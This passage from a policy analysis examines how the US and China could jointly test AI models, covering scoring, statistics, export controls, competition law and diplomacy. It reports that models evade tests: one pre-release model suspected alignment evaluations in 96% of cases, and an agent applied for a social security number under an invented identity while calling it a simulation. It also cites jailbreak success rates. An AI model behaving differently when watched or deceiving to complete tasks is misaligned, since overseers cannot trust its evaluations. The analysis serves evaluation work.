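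A common setup is fairer for ranking models, because every developer faces the same conditions. An adapted setup better shows what a determined user could get out of a model, which matters more when the ability being tested is dangerous. Rivals could report scores from both setups, with a fixed amount of time and computing for the adapted one.

The institutes have measured which details of a setup matter, at least for the models of 2025. In the hacking exercise, Seah and colleagues found that neither rewording the instructions nor removing one tool had a significant effect. Making the output more random worsened one model's performance but not the other's. One model ran out of its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. Agents that work for longer may benefit more from a larger allowance, so testers should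 repeat this check with each new generation of models.

Faulty test machines also lowered some scores. A keyword search found signs of missing files and similar problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The exercises were still solvable, but a rival whose model did badly would have good reason to complain. Testers should therefore keep a full record of each attempt and let the other side read it.

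The Singaporean and Korean institutes agreed on the 12 tasks and the main features of the agent, then built their test environments separately. A result that appears in both environments is less likely to come from one team's programming error. Rivals could do the same without having to run each other's software.

### Scoring and chance

A computer can mark a mathematics answer, but deciding whether an agent behaved safely takes judgement. Human markers are slow, so testers often use another model as a judge. In the fraud and data-leak exercise, one judge model's verdicts differed from the human markers' in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. If rivals relied on such a judge alone, a difference between English and Mandarin scores could come from the judge rather than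 the agent.

Narrow questions reduce this problem. Baek and colleagues gave each task 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria and made them as factual as possible. "No API keys were disclosed in any email" (an API key is a password for software) is easier to mark than a general rule about sensitive information. Graders from both sides could mark the same sample, and the organisers could publish how often the graders disagreed.

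Even with perfect marking, scores vary by chance. Suppose two institutes test the same model on separate random samples of 500 questions and get 70% and 76%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points for the difference between the scores. The 95% range for the true difference is therefore about 0.5 to 11.5 points. If the two tests were really equivalent, a gap of six points or more would appear only about 3% of the time. The institutes should look for a difference in their setups. But if they compared thirty models in this way, they should expect about one such gap by luck.

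Using the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose both institutes use the same 500 questions and the model's results differ on 50 of them. The model is right only at the second institute on 40 of these, and only at the first on the other 10. The gap is still six points, but the standard error is now 1.4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The institutes could then read the answers to those 50 questions to find the cause, much as the three teams did in 2024.

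Many tests are too small to settle close comparisons. One agent in the 2025 exercise passed 57.1% of its tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. With 156 tasks in each language, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points if the two sets are treated as independent samples, so the 9.7-point gap could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues also ran each combination of model and language only once, and gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

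CAISI combines results from many benchmarks with a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek had a 50% chance. The method can compare models that took partly different tests, which would help if each rival kept some questions secret. However, it reduces each model to one number, which averages a near tie in mathematics with a large gap in software.

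### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

So far, the best-known government tests of Chinese models have come from the United States. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. When testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

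The American software developer Eric Hartford replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no hidden back doors or stolen data, and had presented ordinary weaknesses of an open model as a security threat. Even if CAISI's figures are right, they may do little to persuade Beijing, because the minister who oversees CAISI used them to advertise American products.

CAISI answered some possible objections in its later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that the model was running properly. It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. But some of the tests on which DeepSeek trailed most were private, so the company could not repeat them.

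The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July was also narrower than CAISI's usual tests. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards.

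A Chinese institute could not run the same comparison. It can download Kimi, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and the public versions have safeguards that hide some abilities. American officials can therefore measure both countries' models much better than Chinese officials can. A joint test would narrow that gap, which gives China a reason to want one and the United States a reason to hesitate.

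Several Chinese organisations could take part. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to the industry ministry, has run its own AI safety benchmark since 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs FlagEval, both of which have compared Chinese and foreign models. In February 2025 these three bodies and others, including Tsinghua University, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. The association links existing organisations and has no large testing staff of its own, so a foreign partner would still need to know which member would run a test.

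The American partner also has problems. CAISI was recently renamed CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre still issues guidance and, according to NIST, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

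Neither side's testers look neutral, so each side could run the whole benchmark and send its results to a third party, such as Singapore's institute, before seeing the other side's. The third party would publish both sets together. Singapore led the two large exercises of 2025 and has experience in both English and Mandarin.

Rivals may also want to keep some results private. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested but did not say which score belonged to which. This let the institutes compare their methods without embarrassing a company. Rivals could begin the same way, although buyers and regulators would eventually want to know which model was safer.

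### How scores mislead

**Leaked questions.** A model trained on a benchmark's questions scores higher on them than on new questions of equal difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark that the three institutes used in their pilot. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, though most leading models scored about the same on both sets. Rivals could run the same check each year with a few hundred new questions.

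**Training to the test.** A developer can also tune a model to a type of question without seeing the actual test questions. The sign is a high score on one test but lower scores on others of the same skill. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers. It ranked second, but the version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd. Similar tuning may explain why DeepSeek did better on the benchmarks it chose than on CAISI's private tests, but the private tests also covered different skills, so the gap doesn't prove it. Testers should at least check that the version they test is the one people use.

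A tester who makes too little effort can miss an ability. In the 2024 pilot, the British team gave Llama basic instructions for a reading test and got a score of 73.3. The Americans spent more time on their instructions, let the model reason before answering and got 82.7. Rivals might put less effort into testing each other's models, and a developer might put less effort into finding dangerous abilities in its own. To reward effort, both sides could accept the highest score either one gets, as long as the other can reproduce it.

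**Models that suspect a test.** In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The 2025 exercise on agents had already found a few such cases. One agent applied for a US social security number under an invented identity while describing the task as a simulation.

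Testers can check whether a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, or remove signs of a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Neither check works well when a model suspects almost every test, and a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. The problem is more serious for tests of behaviour than for tests of mathematics, where a model usually has no reason to do badly. Rivals should not treat a good score for honesty or obedience as proof of how a model will act in real use.

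### Tests that are too dangerous to share

A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions that would interest someone trying to make one. The questions also reveal what a government knows and which attacks it fears. A rival could learn from detailed results which model to steal, or which step of an attack its own model could already help with. The Canadian institute, in a post that UK AISI summarises, argues for disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous questions and successful ways to defeat safeguards.

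Rivals could share their testing methods without sharing the questions. Each side could tell the other how many questions it uses, how experts check them, how long a model gets to answer and what score would cause alarm. Each would then write its own secret version of the test. The scores would not be directly comparable, but each government would know that the other had tested for the same kind of danger with similar care.

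The parties could use harmless substitute questions to compare the two secret versions. For biology, they might ask a model to plan work with a safe bacterium that requires the same laboratory skills. Both sides could run these questions in full and compare results. If the results matched, each side would have more reason to trust the other's reports on the secret questions. The substitutes would not show whether a model knew the few facts that matter only for weapons.

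Software might eventually let the parties run a secret test on a secret model. The nonprofit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK institute on a pilot of this method. A protected chip received the encrypted model and questions and released only the result. The partners used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and public biology questions as stand-ins for the secret model and test. NIST also lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined. The method works in principle, but China would again have to trust an American chip, and a large frontier model needs many chips at once.

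For the most dangerous tests, each government could tell the other only whether a model scored above or below an agreed threshold. This reveals the least information, but it is the easiest answer to fake. It would work best for open-weight models, because the other government can check the answer by running its own test on the same weights.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

American and Soviet scientists once solved a similar measurement problem with nuclear bombs. The two countries agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they could not agree on how to measure an explosion. The American government accused the Soviets of probable violations, based largely on seismic waves recorded far away. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries these waves better than the rock in Nevada. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a stronger signal than an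 American one of the same size, and estimates that ignored the difference were too high.

The Americans wanted to measure explosions with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and the speed at which it does so indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, which did not require foreign engineers to stand near their weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two sides tried both methods at a test site in each country. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on September 14. Special equipment kept the visitors' cables from picking up signals that could reveal the bomb's design. The countries agreed on detailed measurement rules in 1990, and the treaty finally took effect that December.

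The rock at the two sites affected the readings much as the test setup affects an AI score, and the scientists corrected for it by measuring the same explosions together. They also showed that rivals can let each other measure a weapon without revealing how it works. But a kiloton has a fixed physical meaning, while experts still disagree about how to measure a model's ability to hack. Unlike a bomb, a model can also behave differently when it is being tested. And the treaty took 16 years to come into force, while an AI model would be out of date long before then.

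An AI version could start with open-weight models, which have no secrets left to protect. The United States could nominate Amazon Ergo, and China Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each government's testers would run both models on the same 500 questions in mathematics and software, first with their own setup and then with the other side's. They would exchange full logs and explain any difference in scores too large to be chance. If that worked, they could repeat the exercise with observers in each other's laboratories, and then try harmless substitutes for the more dangerous tests.

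## Chip controls, secrecy, distrust and competition law

American and Chinese testers could compare Amazon Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro without an export licence, because US export controls don't cover weights that anyone can download. Almost any closer cooperation runs into a legal limit, a trade secret or the fear of helping the other side. Governments could easily remove some of these barriers, but others would remain under any treaty.

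### Chips: both governments hold a key

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has often changed the rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of some models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The withdrawal removed the specific control on weights, but a company would still be unwise to send its weights to Beijing, because officials used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

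Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an American chip could rent one abroad. American officials had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A new rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, closes much of this route. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop customers in restricted countries from getting around the limits on shipped chips.

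Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with their headquarters or parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips. At 25% efficiency, that many chips would take 17 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule also adds up the chips in linked data centres, so companies may not be able to avoid the rule by spreading a run over several sites.

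This would give Washington a veto over most neutral sites. For example, a joint laboratory in Singapore with American chips would need a licence if Chinese companies used more than the threshold. It would probably need one anyway, because the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user has an American headquarters or parent.

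China can also block chip sales that the United States has approved. Nvidia's H200 chip matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. In January 2026 the United States began to consider H200 exports to China case by case, and it approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China then withheld permission for large-scale imports because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why. In a suitable data centre, the chips in Hong Kong could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about two and a half months.

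The two governments could lower this barrier quickly by licensing one named site, with inspectors and a fixed number of chips. But that decision could also be reversed quickly. The US government has rewritten its policy several times in two years, so a partner that built its plans on a licence would have to expect another reversal.

### Data, technology and joint science

China also limits what may leave the country. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms and some other AI technologies to the list of exports that need a licence, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. A company must pass a government security review before it exports "important data", or personal data on more than a million people in a year. Rules from March 2024 exempt data from academic cooperation if it contains no personal data or important data.

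A joint collection of mathematics problems would therefore pass easily, while records of users' conversations with a chatbot might not. The definition of important data includes anything that could endanger national security or social stability, so officials can apply it broadly. They have not used these rules to stop Moonshot from publishing model weights, but the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

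The main agreement on joint research between the US and Chinese governments excludes AI. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, and their successors renewed it, usually every five years, until it lapsed in August 2024. In December 2024 the governments renewed it for another five years, but limited it to basic research between government agencies and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. They also added terms on researchers' safety and equal access to data.

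The agreement does not forbid joint work on AI, and universities and companies never depended on it. Government agencies would need a separate agreement to do such work. A stricter rule applies to NASA, which is barred by law from most spending on work with China. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, but China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

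### What competition law lets companies agree

Most of the duplicated work is among American companies, and competition law limits how far they may stop competing. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of the rest. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition unless they bring progress, share the benefit with consumers, go no further than necessary and leave some competition in place.

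| What rival companies might agree | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **To warn one another about attacks and flaws** | Low risk; officials said so about cybersecurity threats in 2014 | Low risk if they leave out prices and business plans |
| **To write common tests and report formats** | Low risk if the process is open and use is voluntary | Much the same conditions |
| **To run a joint research laboratory** | Courts must weigh its benefits; a registered venture pays only actual damages if it loses, not triple | Exempt if the competitors' combined market share is at most 25% |
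| **To stop members from doing similar research elsewhere** | Generally outside the special protection for joint research | Within the exemption during the project, but not afterwards |
| **To cap training or delay releases together** | Could count as collusion | Could count as collusion |

Past antitrust cases are awkward precedents for the last row. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that paused training together would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that engineers could not defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would make buildings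 unsafe. A company would be making a similar argument if it defended a training pause by saying that competition itself was dangerous.

Uncertainty about competition law may be enough to discourage cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but focused on those already released. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. The companies also had a commercial reason to hide unreleased models, so the case is weak evidence that the law deterred them. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cited the case in 2026 comments asking American competition officials for clearer guidance. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) examined fourteen forms of AI cooperation under EU law and proposed ways to reduce any conflicts with it.

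Companies may still imitate one another, because rivals that independently decide to follow one company's pause have made no agreement. Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. But to verify this, companies would have to exchange information about their training plans, and a prosecutor could cite that exchange as evidence of a secret agreement.

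A government can remove the antitrust problem by ordering the limit itself, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also sponsor a voluntary agreement for national defence, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims, but only under American law. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from jointly limiting output or new technology, with exemptions for research and the public interest, so a pact that included Moonshot would need clearance from Chinese regulators and probably from the EU.

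### The dispute over distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model from its answers, without access to its weights. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because a weaker model can learn from them how to approach similar problems.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also alleges that they broke the American companies' terms of use by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and hiding behind resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies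 call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, objects that the advisory offers no evidence.

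The advisory gives names and dates, but some of them are hard to reconcile. According to the advisory, DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period and months after the first versions of R1 and V3, though the agencies may mean later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had to withdraw it from June 12 to July 1, so Moonshot could have had access to it for only a few weeks before releasing Kimi K3 in July.

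Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the amount of data involved better. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Such data cannot replace the training of a base model, but it can replace a good deal of the expert labelling and trial and error in later training, where recent Chinese models have gained much of their ability. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of those gains came from distillation.

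Distillation makes even cautious cooperation harder, because a rival with ordinary paid access to a model can use its answers to train their own. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious customers and subtly alter the answers they get. A foreign institute running a large benchmark also sends thousands of difficult questions from a few accounts, so it could be mistaken for such a customer and get altered answers that distort its scores. Joint testers would need registered accounts and the developer's promise not to alter the answers.

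Secrecy has also affected allies. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that in September Anthropic declined to give the British institute its latest model before release. By December, however, the institute had examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

### Why know-how is harder to share than chips

A government that lends chips to a rival can count them, inspect them and cut off their power, but it can't take back an idea that a visiting engineer remembers. Know-how is also hard to trade fairly, because a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay.

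Small ideas can matter a great deal. Telling a model to "think step by step", an example given by Bucknall and colleagues, greatly improved results on many tasks, and anyone who reads the instruction can use it.

Because algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, learning the leader's methods would be worth roughly 80% more chips to a developer that trails by four months only because its methods are worse. If the developer trailed by a year, the methods would be worth about six times as many chips, almost enough to cancel the difference in compute between the United States and China, and the leader could not take them back once they were shared.

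Partners can reduce the exposure by working on old methods, or by letting visitors send code to a guarded site and take away only approved results, but either approach would mean sharing less of what makes pooling valuable.

### When a country refuses to get richer

Suppose the United States and China can each share their experimental results. The United States starts with 100 points of AI capability and China with 60. A country that shares loses 5 points in effort and security. American results are worth 35 points to China, and Chinese results are worth 25 to the United States.

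| | China shares | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States shares** | US 120, China 90 | US 95, China 95 |
| **The United States withholds** | US 125, China 55 | US 100, China 60 |

Two countries do better if both share their results than if neither does. But each does 5 points better by withholding, whatever the other does, so without checks both withhold. Exchanging results in small batches would help, because a country that cheated would not receive the next batch.

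Even perfect checks leave a second problem. If both share, the United States gains 20 points and China gains 30, so the American lead shrinks from 40 points to 30. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states often refuse profitable cooperation for this reason. Let k be the weight that a country puts on its rival's gain. It accepts a deal only if

own gain > k × rival's gain

The United States refuses if its k is above 0.67, because its gain of 20 is then less than 30k. China refuses only if its k is above 1.5. If China pays the United States with something worth 5 points, such as data or a reliable supply of rare earths, each side gains 25, and both accept as long as each k is below 1. More generally, some division of the gains satisfies both countries only if the two values of k multiply to less than 1, so no payment works when each country minds the other's gain as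 much as it values its own.

American officials sometimes talk as if k were very high. Chen and Li quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Yet Bessent expected the two governments to share good practice on testing. An official can weigh a rival's gains differently depending on what the rival gets, and a better safety test adds less to Chinese power than a better training method.

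### A model of the race

Distrust can also make each developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

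Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. An enmity e of 0 means that a team doesn't care who wins, while 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team settles on a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. More rivals or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

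| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these examples, merging teams and reducing enmity both lower the risk, while information about capabilities raises it. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Comparing benchmark scores before rivals have agreed on anything else could therefore increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

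The percentages depend on strong assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, one team wins the only prize, only the winner can cause a disaster, and any added safety slows development. Real developers release AI models every few months, the runner-up still finds customers, and a weak competitor can also cause an accident. Some safety work also improves products. Even in the model, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is unlikely to be a weak, desperate team.

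### Which safety research gives least away

Bucknall and colleagues examined where rivals could work together on technical safety. They considered four dangers: the work might advance AI's dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. After weighing these dangers in four areas, they judged verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

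Verification means checking claims, such as how much compute a training run used. It mostly confirms what a developer already knows about its own system, so it rarely makes a model stronger. But inspectors might learn how a data centre protects itself, and a partner might plant a hidden flaw in the verification tools that would later let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find such flaws.

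Protocols include safety frameworks, definitions of an incident and standards for protecting model weights. The parties need not reveal secrets to agree on them, because they are writing down what they already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies try to bend international standards in their favour.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster for safety research could also be used to train an AI weapon, and a partner could tamper with it. Evaluations rarely improve a model directly, but the methods testers find for drawing out its full ability can make a rival's model more useful. A precise test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer a target to train towards. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this risk than tests for hacking.

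These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits. A protocol may be safe to share because it changes little, while an evaluation of biological risks may be worth some exposure.

### Are the barriers right?

The race model contains a good argument for keeping chip controls. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, that level is 0.4. If sharing halves the lead, safety falls to 0.2 unless enmity also halves. Cooperation raises safety only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Chip controls widen the lead, while a joint project gives the follower methods it will still have if the project collapses. Distillation strengthens the argument because it suggests that a determined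 follower will take more than its partner meant to share.

The argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to improve safety. But America's lead over China gives OpenAI little room to slow down, because its closest rivals are Anthropic and Google. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened safety promises with competitors in mind. To use the national lead to allow more time for testing, the US government would have to restrain American companies or let them restrain one another, and competition law makes the latter difficult.

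The best case for lowering the barriers starts with the risk of accidents. If the American and Chinese programmes each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster that harms both countries, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%. If the United States shared a safety method that halved the Chinese risk, that chance would fall to 7.4%, so the United States would be safer even if it got nothing in return.

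Chip controls may also become less effective over time. Chinese companies that cannot rely on American chips have a reason to buy domestic ones, which helps Chinese chipmakers improve. Once China has a complete supply chain of its own, the US can no longer offer chips as a reward, threaten to withhold them or build checks into them. China's refusal of the H200s suggests that it would rather accept a shortage now than remain dependent. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so easier sales might only have delayed its development. China's supply chain is also still small, and the country has about 10% of the world's AI compute even counting domestic chips.

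The accident argument supports sharing safety methods much more than sharing a frontier model. Bucknall and colleagues describe a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet bombs had them too.

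## What governments have agreed and how further steps could be ordered

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for warnings about incidents. The published terms of both agreements are only a few sentences long, and the two governments word them differently. They have not announced any exchange of AI safety methods comparable to the sharing of the nuclear locks.

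### From Bletchley to Beijing

The United States and China first endorsed the same text on AI risk in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In that text, the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. They promised to identify shared risks and develop policies for them, but did not commit to any test, limit or deadline.

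Later that month, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco to start official talks on AI, according to Fudan University. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions.

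In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, so neither can easily deny having made it, but it includes no way to verify compliance. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with leading to a later agreement, but *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) counts the earlier dialogues as failures.

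Official talks then stopped for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls the gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved frontier systems.

### Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and met Xi Jinping. Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology, as CSIS' *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out. Four days after the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

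China had suggested that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, lead the talks. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported that expectations were low because neither ministry specialises in AI. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This arrangement gives AI the attention of senior officials who meet often. But it also puts AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs, so either side could hold up progress on one to gain something on the other.

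Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government then published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version. The table compares the two lists and adds what officials said in November.

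| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next round** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Warning channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Testing before release** | Bessent expected an exchange of good practice | Not in the September list |
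| **Human control** | Humans must take part in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, so he probably means the same technology. Even so, if an ordinary open-weight model helped criminals attack a bank, an American official could argue that the channel did not apply because no superintelligence was involved.

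On November 10, Bessent said he expected the talks to cover ways of keeping human judgement in command of AI, besides the exchange on testing, and that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems, according to The Straits Times. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks, and Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

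Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails were good but had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September he had been reluctant to add any. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he still opposed worldwide rules and warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Trump seems willing to make a few direct promises to China but not to accept an international regulator. That leaves room for alerts and exchanges between testers, but not for a treaty organisation with power over American companies.

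Bessent later said that the presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions only human control in general, and without an agreed text nobody can tell whether a "major" action includes a cyberattack or a drone swarm strike. Neither account mentions a session of the AI dialogue promised for November, so it is unclear whether officials held one.

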